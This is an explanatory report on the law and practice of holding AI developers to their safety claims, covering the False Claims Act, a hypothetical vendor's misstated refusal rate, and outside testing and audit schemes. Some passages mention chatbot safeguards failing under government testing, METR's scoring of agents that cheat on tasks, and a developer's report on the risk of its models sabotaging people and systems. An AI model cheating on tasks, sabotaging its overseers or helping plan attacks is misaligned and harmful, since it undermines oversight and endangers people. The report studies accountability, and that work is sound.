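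The settlements only partly support this worry. The FTC accused Evolv of making sweeping promises, several with no number attached, and of leaving out facts about a favourable report, not of reporting an unflattering result. Texas allowed Pieces to publish an error rate but required it to say what the rate meant. Narrow claims are also easier to substantiate than broad ones. Larkfield could support a score on 500 questions with a single test record, but no test it could afford would support the claim that its chatbot is "reliable for every resident".

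The objection is much stronger when a vendor discloses nothing. An omission is deceptive only if it makes the seller's other statements or conduct misleading, and companies have no general legal duty to run safety tests or publish the results. A cautious vendor could therefore stop giving figures, and many vendors already provide little information on the forms they fill in for local governments. Enforcement against false figures would work better alongside a purchasing rule that requires vendors to supply some figures, because they could not then avoid the risk by saying nothing.

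Regulators can also reduce the risk for honest companies through the cases they choose. A developer that publishes a bad result, or corrects an error soon after finding it, gives buyers information they would otherwise lack. If the FTC treated such disclosures mainly as admissions, other developers would have a good reason not to make them. It would discourage candour less if it concentrated on companies whose advertising contradicts results they kept to themselves. The demands of October 2026 should allow it to look for such contradictions, provided that the companies kept records of their tests and marketing.

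## False safety statements in bids under the US False Claims Act

The FTC could not recover the money that schools had paid Evolv. When federal money pays for a product, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses. A false safety claim in a bid could break this law, but only if the vendor knew the claim was false and it mattered to the government's decision to pay. No published case under the Act appears to have depended on a claim about an AI model's safety or accuracy, so lawyers have to reason from cases about clinics, pharmacies and security guards.

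### Who can sue, and for how much

Under the Act, a "claim" is a request for money, such as an invoice, not a statement about a product. The U.S. Code's *False claims* section makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim, causes someone else to submit one, or uses a false record or statement material to one. A model card attached to a bid is therefore not a claim, but it could be a false statement material to the invoices that follow.

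The Act can also reach companies that have no federal contract. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that an AI developer could be liable for causing a contractor's false invoices if it knew that government requirements applied to its product. The Act also covers requests to a local government for money if any of the money comes from federal funds and the spending advances a federal programme. A false statement in a bid from Larkfield, the invented vendor, could therefore fall under the Act if a county paid for the company's chatbot with a federal housing grant.

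A company that loses a False Claims Act case must pay three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim that was originally $5,000 to $10,000 and has since been raised for inflation. A court may order only double damages if the company reports the violation within 30 days of learning about it, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any case has begun and before it knows of an investigation.

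Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take over the case. Under the U.S. Code, the person who sued normally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government takes over, and 25% to 30% if it does not. Whistleblowers filed nearly 1,300 of these suits in fiscal year 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026).

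These payments could matter for safety claims because few people outside a company see its test records. The Act protects contractors as well as employees from retaliation, so an outside tester would have protection that California's SB 53 does not give. Someone who has only read about a misleading card would find it harder to sue, because courts must normally dismiss a private suit that repeats allegations from the news media or a federal report, unless the person suing is an original source, such as an engineer whose own knowledge adds something important.

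### False statements and half-truths

The leading case on what makes a claim false is the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar*. *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026) describes the facts. A teenager died after a bad reaction to medication she was prescribed at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, using codes for services such as individual therapy. It did not disclose that some staff lacked the licences and supervision that state rules required.

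The Court held that the codes were "misleading half-truths" because they showed what kind of service the clinic had provided but left out facts the government needed to judge it. Lawyers call this theory implied false certification, because a company that asks for payment implies that it has met the important requirements.

The Court said the theory applies "at least" where an invoice makes specific representations about goods or services, and courts have disagreed about what "at least" means. The federal appeals court for the western states requires a specific representation, but the one that covers Virginia and Maryland does not. The second court allowed a case against Triple Canopy, a security company whose invoices listed the number of guards at an Iraqi airbase and their hours but did not mention marksmanship. Some of the guards had not passed the shooting test that the contract required.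 The court reasoned that anyone reading the invoices would probably assume, wrongly, that the company had met the contract's core requirements.

An AI vendor's invoice for "500 user licences" resembles Triple Canopy's because it includes a quantity but no statement about quality. In the western states, a plaintiff might therefore have to rely on the bid and argue that a false statement in it won the contract and so made every invoice under that contract fraudulent.

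In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a criminal wire fraud case, the Supreme Court rejected a defence similar to one a vendor might raise, that the product worked and the agency got what it paid for. A contractor had won painting work from Pennsylvania's transport department by misrepresenting a disadvantaged business's participation. The Court upheld the convictions even though the contractor finished the painting to the department's satisfaction, making more than $20 million in gross profit. The False Claims Act is a different law, and a working product could still reduce the damages under it.

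### What the vendor believed

The Act punishes only "knowing" falsehoods. The leading case on this is the Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). Pharmacy chains had offered customers discounts but reported their higher retail prices to federal health programmes as their "usual and customary" prices. Whistleblowers presented evidence that the companies believed they should report the discounted prices and tried to hide them from regulators.

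A lower court had ruled for the companies because the phrase "usual and customary" was ambiguous, and a reasonable person could have read it their way. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that scienter depends on what the company itself believed when it submitted the claim, and it set out three forms:

- actual knowledge, where the company is aware that the claim is false;
- deliberate ignorance, where it is aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and intentionally avoids checking;
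- reckless disregard, where it is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and submits the claim anyway.

Nobody has to prove that the company specifically intended to defraud the government.

This ruling matters for AI because many safety terms have no standard definition. Suppose a vendor counts an answer as a "refusal" if the model gives a warning and then explains how to write a phishing email. If the vendor's own staff thought this count was misleading, the vendor could not escape liability by arguing that someone else might honestly define the word that way. But a vendor that sincerely held an odd definition might escape liability. SB 53 is stricter because its exception protects only beliefs that are both honest and reasonable.

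Courts also disagree about whether a plaintiff must prove the company knew that the requirement mattered to the government. Many have required this proof since *Escobar*. Benedetto and colleagues report that in 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that it was not needed where the company had made an express false statement. A wrong number in a model card would be an express false statement.

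### Whether the government would have cared

Under the Act, a statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment or could influence it. In *Escobar* the Court called this test "demanding" and said it helps a plaintiff if the government consistently refuses to pay when contractors break the same requirement, or if the violation "goes to the essence of the bargain". Minor violations are not material. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Duh, It’s Fraud*, the Court also said that the government paying in full despite knowing about the violation is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material.

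Lawyers disagree about how strict this standard is. Mann, in *Opinion analysis*, reads the decision as requiring a falsehood serious enough that the government would actually withhold payment. Covington's *The Essence of the Bargain* (2026) reports that the government has since argued for a looser test, which can be met if a reasonable person would attach importance to the violation. A purchasing officer might care about a misleading refusal rate and still pay the invoice, so a case about a model card could depend on which test the court applies.

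A plaintiff can lose even when the hidden information concerns safety. In *Petratos v. Genentech* (2017), a whistleblower alleged that a drug company had concealed safety data about a cancer drug. He essentially conceded that the drug regulator would not have acted differently and the government would have kept paying for the drug even if it had known everything. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case.

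### The materiality label in federal AI contracts

In the budget office's December 2025 memo on language models, Vought told agencies that they "should" identify the relevant requirements as material, so the label has an effect only where an agency writes it into a contract. His stated purpose was to support ending a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Baker Botts, a law firm, saw a different purpose, arguing in March 2026 that the memo's wording appears designed to help establish materiality under *Escobar*. The firm also wrote that the budget office had declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", but the memo left that designation to agencies.

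Expressly labeling a requirement a condition of payment would still help a plaintiff. Courts consider such labels, and a vendor that signed a contract containing one would struggle to argue that it didn't know the requirement mattered.

But the Supreme Court said in *Escobar* that "the label the Government attaches to a requirement" does not decide whether it is material. Either side can win whether or not the requirement carries a label. If a label were enough, an agency could turn any small breach of contract into fraud by calling the term material. Baker Botts accepts in a footnote that labelling alone cannot establish materiality, citing a 2018 case in which a court found a breach of trade rules immaterial because the government had kept buying from the company after learning of it.

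The label may also miss many safety claims. Vought applied it to the documents and information that agencies request to check a model's truthfulness and neutrality. That purpose clearly covers a false result from a political bias test, but it might not cover one from a biology test, which has little to do with either principle. A vendor could also argue that it was only required to supply a model card, and that it did so. The plaintiff's reply, that the agency had asked for an accurate card, is the better argument, but it would be weaker if officials routinely filed the cards without reading them.

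### Settlements over cybersecurity

The closest comparison is with contractors that made false statements about cybersecurity. The Justice Department started an initiative against them in 2021, and in fiscal 2025 it recovered more than $52 million in nine settlements, an average of about $5.8 million. The total was less than 1% of the record $6.8 billion recovered under the Act that year. K&L Gates points out that these cases do not require a breach, because the department's theory is that the contractor misrepresented its security. Pennsylvania State University, for example, paid $1.25 million over allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in defence contracts.

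In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations about its products' cybersecurity. The department alleged that from 2016 to 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies machines whose software had security weaknesses, without an adequate programme for finding and fixing them. It also alleged that Illumina falsely stated that the software met recognised cybersecurity standards. The department contended that the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. A former Illumina director, who had brought the case, received $1.9 million, about 19% of the total. The settlement included no finding that Illumina was liable.

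By the same reasoning, an agency would not have to wait for someone to misuse a chatbot before suing over a false claim about how often it refuses harmful requests. But many cybersecurity contracts refer to detailed federal standards, and an inspector can check whether a company has put a particular control in place. AI contracts have no comparable standard for refusals. The settlements also give little guidance on how a court would rule, because a company facing triple damages may settle even if it has a good defence.

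### A 98% refusal rate in a bid

Suppose a company called Larkfield bids to supply a federal housing agency with an AI assistant for $50,000 a month over two years. It attaches a model card reporting that the assistant refused 98% of 1,000 harmful requests. Larkfield ran this test on its spring version, which had a filter that blocked suspicious requests before they reached the model. The agency will get the autumn version, which has no filter and would refuse only 81%, answering 190 of the 1,000 requests instead of 20.

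The 98% figure is correct for the spring version, but an official would naturally assume that a card attached to a bid describes the product on offer. That makes the card a half-truth, like the clinic's billing codes. Larkfield would have a good defence if its bid had said plainly that the autumn version had no filter and that nobody had tested it. If the only clue was a version number deep inside the card, a court would have to decide whether the bid was still misleading.

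Whether Larkfield acted knowingly depends on what its staff believed.

| What happened at Larkfield | Likely finding |
| --- | --- |
| The sales director had seen the 81% result and attached the old card anyway | Actual knowledge |
| An engineer warned that the card was probably wrong, and the director told him not to run a new test | Deliberate ignorance |
| The director knew that the filter was gone and that the score depended on it, but submitted the bid anyway | Probably reckless disregard |
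| The director honestly believed that the autumn version still had the filter | No knowledge, even if the mistake was careless |
| The director learned the truth in the sixth month and kept sending invoices | Possible liability for the later invoices only |

Honest mistakes may be the most common source of false safety statements in bids, because sales staff often copy technical claims that other people wrote. A director may not know that a safety filter described in a bid is gone, and the engineer who does know may be unaware of the bid. In a 2010 case against the contractor SAIC, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a plaintiff cannot prove a company's knowledge by adding together what different employees innocently knew. A company that keeps its engineers and sales staff apart could benefit from this rule, unless it does so to avoid learning the truth.

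The case also depends on how the agency evaluated bids. If the agency had required a refusal rate of at least 95% and would have rejected any bid below that rate, the false figure would almost certainly be material. If it had only asked for a model card and given no points for the contents, Larkfield could argue that the figure made no difference.

Larkfield's position would be even stronger if the agency had run its own test, found the 81% rate, and kept paying in full. The agency might even have preferred fewer refusals, which the General Services Administration sought through the ban it proposed in March 2026 and later dropped. A vendor could cite that preference to show that a lower refusal rate would not have stopped the government from paying. If the agency had instead demanded a new filter and withheld payment until it arrived, that would be good evidence that the refusal rate mattered.

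The amount at stake depends on how a court measures the loss. If the missing filter would have cost $5,000 a month, the agency lost $120,000 over two years, and triple damages would be $360,000. Twenty-four false invoices at the unadjusted maximum penalty would add $240,000, for a total of $600,000, or half the value of the contract. An engineer who brought the case would receive $90,000 to $150,000 if the government joined, or $150,000 to $180,000 if it did not. If the court decided that the assistant was worthless without the filter, triple damages alone would be $3.6 million.

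Triple damages deter little when the price is very low. At Grok's federal price of 42 cents, they would total $1.26, so nearly all the money recovered would come from penalties.

### Why no AI case has tested these rules

The law firm O'Melveny noted in March 2026 that the government had already acted against companies for exaggerating what their AI products could do, but had not used the False Claims Act. The firm's nearest example under the Act is a case against Sutter Health, a hospital group accused of using data mining to push doctors towards diagnoses that brought higher payments. That case concerned the software's effect on medical bills, not a vendor's claims about the software. A case about a model's safety could exist without the public knowing, because these suits begin in secret for 60 days and courts can extend that period.

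In *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, Fina and Suzor expect such cases and describe several obstacles. Agencies accept some inaccuracy when they buy AI, so an error may not be material. Vendors may say they could not have known how an opaque model would behave. Officials make the final decisions, so a vendor could blame them for any harm. The model may have changed by the time of the lawsuit, so that nobody can rerun the original test.

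Most of these obstacles would be smaller in a case like Larkfield's. A vendor may not understand why its model answers a harmful request, but it can know which version it tested and whether the filter was on. An agency that accepts some wrong answers from a model has not agreed to accept a false test report. The changing model is a more serious obstacle, because a plaintiff could not measure the autumn version's true refusal rate if Larkfield had not kept a copy. Internal test logs and emails would then be the best evidence, and an insider would be most likely to know about them.

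### Challenges by rival bidders

A company that loses a federal contract can challenge the award in a bid protest, often before the agency has paid the winner anything. It can file with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, or with the Court of Federal Claims. At the GAO, a company generally has ten days to file after it learned, or should have learned, of the problem, and the office decides within 100 days. A prompt protest usually stops work on the contract until the GAO decides.

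If Larkfield won with the 98% figure, a rival could protest to the GAO that the agency had relied on a material misrepresentation. The rival would have to show that the figure probably had a significant effect on the evaluation, but it would not have to prove fraud under the False Claims Act. The GAO could recommend that the agency reevaluate the bids or exclude Larkfield. Agencies nearly always follow its recommendations, although they are not binding.

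The rival's main difficulty would be finding out about the missing filter, because bidders do not normally see each other's proposals. Its lawyers may get access to confidential documents once a protest is under way, but the company needs specific grounds to file one. If Larkfield had published both its model card and the autumn version's release notes, the rival could compare them within the ten days, but it could not do the same with unpublished test results.

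## Outside testing and auditing of developers' safety claims

Most people who doubt a developer's safety claim, including losing bidders for a government contract, cannot see the developer's unpublished test results. Outsiders can check a claim by testing the public product, testing the model before its release, reviewing the developer's own safety report, or auditing the company. All but the first require the developer's cooperation, which American developers have so far given voluntarily and on their own terms.

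### Four ways to check a claim

| Method | Access it needs | Who usually pays | What becomes public | What it can establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing the public product | An ordinary account | The tester | Whatever the tester chooses to publish | Whether outsiders can verify a claim about the product's behaviour, and whether a sweeping claim is false |
| Government testing before release | The unreleased model, often with reduced safeguards | Taxpayers | In the United States, almost nothing since June 2026 | Whether independent results agree with the developer's, but only for officials who see them |
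| Review of a developer's report | The report, and any records that the developer shares | The developer, or the reviewer's own funders | Often a written review | Whether the report is complete, and whether its conclusion would mislead |
| Full audit | Internal records, systems and staff | Usually the developer | A summary or redacted report | In principle, whether claims are complete, verifiable, accurate and not misleading |

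Accuracy is the hardest of these properties to check. Suppose Larkfield, the invented chatbot vendor, reports that its assistant refused 99% of harmful requests, and a university that writes its own requests measures 90%. Larkfield may have made up its figure, or the university may have written harder requests or tested a later version. Larkfield's test logs would probably show which explanation is right, but the university cannot see them. A government tester given access to an unreleased model has the same difficulty unless the developer also shares its records.

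*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. That information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a developer softened or withheld bad results.

### What a failed safeguard does to a published claim

The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reported that the safeguards of four widely used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) could fail.

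The finding disproves any claim that the safeguards always work, but it does not show how often they fail, which the auditors did not try to estimate. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the auditors agreed with Anthropic that they had run too few trials for statistical significance, and that the results applied to one point in time and should not be used to rank the four products.

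A carefully worded claim can also remain true after outside testers find a weakness. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Opus 5.5, and the discovery of a less serious one would not contradict that. But a purchasing officer who had taken the statement to mean that nobody could get past the safeguards would then have to revise that view.

The finding matters most where a developer relies on safeguards to justify a release, as Meta did with Muse Spark, because the developer then needs to show how often the safeguards fail and how much effort it takes to defeat them. It does not affect an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A company that kept making absolute claims after November 2026 would also struggle to use the exception in California's SB 53 for statements that are both honest and reasonable.

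The developers replied that their products had changed. Google said that the auditors had tested earlier models, and Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, described protections they had added since. OpenAI reported that its newer GPT-6 Astra model generally refused more of the requests, but no outsider had verified this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). These claims may all be true, but buyers again have only the developers' word about the current products.

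The auditors did not disclose which chatbot produced which result, and they kept their methods secret so that nobody could copy them. That was sensible, but it means an official can't compare the finding with any one company's system card.

### The US government's testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST, tests models before their developers release them. It has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, when CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

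NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes unusually good access to models. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Testing can take place before release, while the developer still has time to fix any problems found.

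Few of the results have reached the public. In late 2024 the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But the center has recently become much more secretive. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, had removed the announcement of the three new agreements from its website. Reuters found that the link led to an error page and later redirected to the center's site. Neither the department nor the White House gave Reuters an explanation.

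A month later, unnamed people told the press that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. After President Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The center continued to test models internally.

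The US center for AI safety had still not resumed publishing in November. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent director. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center influence and money.

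The executive order moves some testing to security agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect, but objects that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Developers would presumably learn their models' scores, but the companies that run power grids and hospitals might not.

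Developers take part voluntarily, under terms that are secret. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these tests, but it did not publish the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

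### How much the government could publish

Keeping test results secret has benefits. Developers are more willing to give testers a model without safeguards if the testers will not publish its weaknesses, and a report on an unfixed flaw could help an attacker. Since no law obliges developers to cooperate, a center that embarrassed them might lose access to their models.

However, a complete ban on publication keeps much more than the dangerous details secret. The center could state which version it had tested, when and in which fields, and whether its results contradicted the developer's card, without helping anyone build a weapon. The STREAM standard would also have a government institute vouch for details that a developer withholds, which a center cannot do if it says nothing in public.

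The British government's AI Security Institute has been more visible than the American center, CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer, or reported them only in private. Funding could be part of the reason, since CAISI receives $10 million a year and estimates of the British institute's budget range from almost six to about eight times that amount.

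But readers often learn of the British findings from the developer's card, where the developer decides how prominently to present them. Simula's complaint that Anthropic had not disclosed declines in safety prominently enough was partly about one of these findings.

Government testers face the same technical problems as other testers. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods measured only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the right result, so testers need to examine every step. They also have to decide how to score what they find. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied about 24-fold depending on how METR scored cheating.

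### Reviewing a developer's own report

A reviewer can check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion without testing the model. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models, mainly Claude Opus 4, might sabotage the people and systems around them. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but it doubted some of the arguments and evidence and suggested improvements for future reports.

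A reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion for its own reasons while finding the developer's argument weak, so a summary that says only "METR agreed" leaves out the more useful half of METR's finding. A weak argument may do no harm when a model is plainly not dangerous, but the developer may use it again for a more capable model whose safety is less obvious.

Reviewers can also notice gaps in a developer's evidence without running the model. MCNAIR, for example, observed that Anthropic's newest automated test for novel weapons dated from May. But reviewers can only make recommendations, and Anthropic's summary for its next model, Opus 5.5, still cited no outside testing on novel weapons.

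The developer usually sets the terms of a review. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. Control over publication could distort the public record even if every reviewer were honest. If outsiders wrote five favourable reviews and five critical ones, and developers allowed publication of all the favourable reviews but only one critical review, 83% of the published reviews would be favourable, compared with half of those written.

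### The scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine companies' confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as accountants do with company finances. The auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims. They would also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Auditors would examine the whole company, since a test of one model can miss risks from weak security, poor decisions or models that the company uses only internally. Anthropic's claim about the pace of its AI research, for example, concerned the whole company, but METR had only a short time to test one model. An auditor could ask for records of how Anthropic allocated its computing power and interview its staff.

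Because audits differ in depth, the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in a conclusion.

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The proposal recommends this level for all frontier developers, meaning those whose models are no more than a year behind the most advanced.
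- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 has auditors take still less for granted. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

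The last of these is an important admission because, at the levels possible today, a developer determined to deceive its auditor might succeed. An AAL-1 audit could still catch a mislabelled version or an unsupported conclusion, and honest mistakes of this kind are probably more common than elaborate fraud. But a purchasing officer who reads "independently audited" probably wouldn't know the level of the audit unless the vendor also stated it.

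Audit findings would come with conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer held. For example, if an auditor had approved Fable 5's biology safeguards in June 2026, the approval should have lapsed in August, when Anthropic loosened the safeguards. Occasional detailed audits would cover matters that change slowly, such as governance. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would check for smaller changes between reviews.

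The paper also recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. This would go well beyond the budget office's memo on language models, which lets an agency rely entirely on the vendor's documents. Required audits would help a county less. Larkfield is not a frontier developer, so an audit would cover the model underneath its chatbot but not Larkfield's own filters, instructions and test results.

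Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems or other products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations could gain business if audits became routine. The contributors who work for them also know better than most what developers withhold. According to the paper, not every contributor endorses every claim in it.

### What Audit Cards ask auditors to disclose

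*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators publish a structured account of themselves and their work, either as a separate document or as part of a system card. Throughout, they would justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings. They would also report on six subjects.

The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced models, dated from 2023 to early 2025, to see how much of this information evaluators already gave. A report earned 2 points for covering a subject comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

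| Subject | What auditors should report | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who they are | Their expertise, background and record | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | The system, the purpose, and what would make the findings out of date | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, with or without safeguards; time, computing power and money | 0.35 |
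| Integrity | How the auditors got the job, and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent checks on the work, and a way to request corrections | 1.10 |

The reports usually described what the evaluators did, but seldom who had paid them or how much access they had. Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research or government institutes), and all seven scored 0 for integrity, which includes the question of pay. The only three reports that scored any points for integrity came from developers. Across all subjects, the outside evaluators' reports averaged just under 1 point and the developers' reports about 0.8.

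The joint British and American government reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each averaged 1.25, and only two of the 20 scored higher. The White House has kept CAISI from publishing successors to these and other reports.

Staufer and colleagues measured only what evaluators reported, not how well they tested, so an auditor could get full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed its work. A score of 0 for integrity does not mean that an auditor had a conflict of interest, because one that took no fee but did not mention it scored the same as one that hid a large fee. The scores predate the many outside tests of 2026.

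Even so, the missing information could change a buyer's mind. If the testers of Evolv's weapon scanner had disclosed their ties to the company, school officials would have had a reason to ask more questions. A company's influence over the wording of a report is harder to regulate, because the company should be able to correct factual mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a formal chance to do this while barring undue influence over the conclusions, but companies and testers may disagree about which corrections are factual.

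### When the company pays its assessor

Federal purchasing already has a large outside assessment system called FedRAMP, in which independent assessors check the security of cloud services that companies want to sell to agencies. ProPublica found that the companies pay their own assessors. An assessor known to be strict may therefore lose customers to a more lenient one.

Under this arrangement, a buyer would learn little from the section on pay in an Audit Card, even if the assessor filled it in truthfully, because the company hires and pays every assessor in the programme. When all the assessors have the same conflict of interest, disclosing it does not help a buyer choose between them, and it does not remove the incentive. Disclosure is more useful where practices vary, because a buyer can then give more weight to a test that the developer did not pay for.

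*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standardising their terms of engagement, and making people wait before moving between the industry and audit firms. It also proposes accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Accreditation alone would probably not be enough, since FedRAMP's assessors must also be accredited.

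Standard terms are meant to stop a company from seeking out a lenient auditor. Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault. A company with one assigned auditor then has a 20% chance of an undeserved clean report. If it can consult all five and publish only the most favorable result, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if every auditor is honest.

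Neither disclosure nor standard terms would change who pays the auditors. The paper treats this problem as unresolved and calls for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could appoint the auditors and pay them from it. Developers would still bear the cost but could not reward a favourable report. The public body would itself need to be independent, and the recent history of CAISI suggests that this would be difficult to guarantee.

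### Audit laws, pledges and the White House accord

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory, with a law, SB 315, that requires annual audits from 2028. Because these audits cover compliance, they should be most useful in disputes that depend on confidential records. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, outsiders could only compare OpenAI's documents, but an auditor could ask to see the tests behind the company's claim about the model's limited autonomy.

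An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework may say little about whether the framework is any good. A developer that promises to "consider appropriate evaluations" could pass easily, while one that promises a human uplift trial with 200 participants could fail by recruiting 180. Annual audits could therefore encourage vaguer frameworks unless the auditor also judges whether the promises are adequate.

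In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, requires large developers only to disclose what role outside evaluators played, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could watch tests as they happen and learn about those left out of the system card. This would address selective reporting, which outsiders can hardly detect from the finished card alone. But the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dismiss them.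 The pledges would be more convincing if the evaluators had a fixed term and could publish without the company's consent.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The external auditor could be anything from a firm with full access to one that reads the company's own summary.

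Signatories could still face consequences if they advertise these arrangements. A company that tells customers an independent auditor has verified its safeguards is making a factual claim, and the FTC could ask for the evidence behind it, including what the auditor saw.
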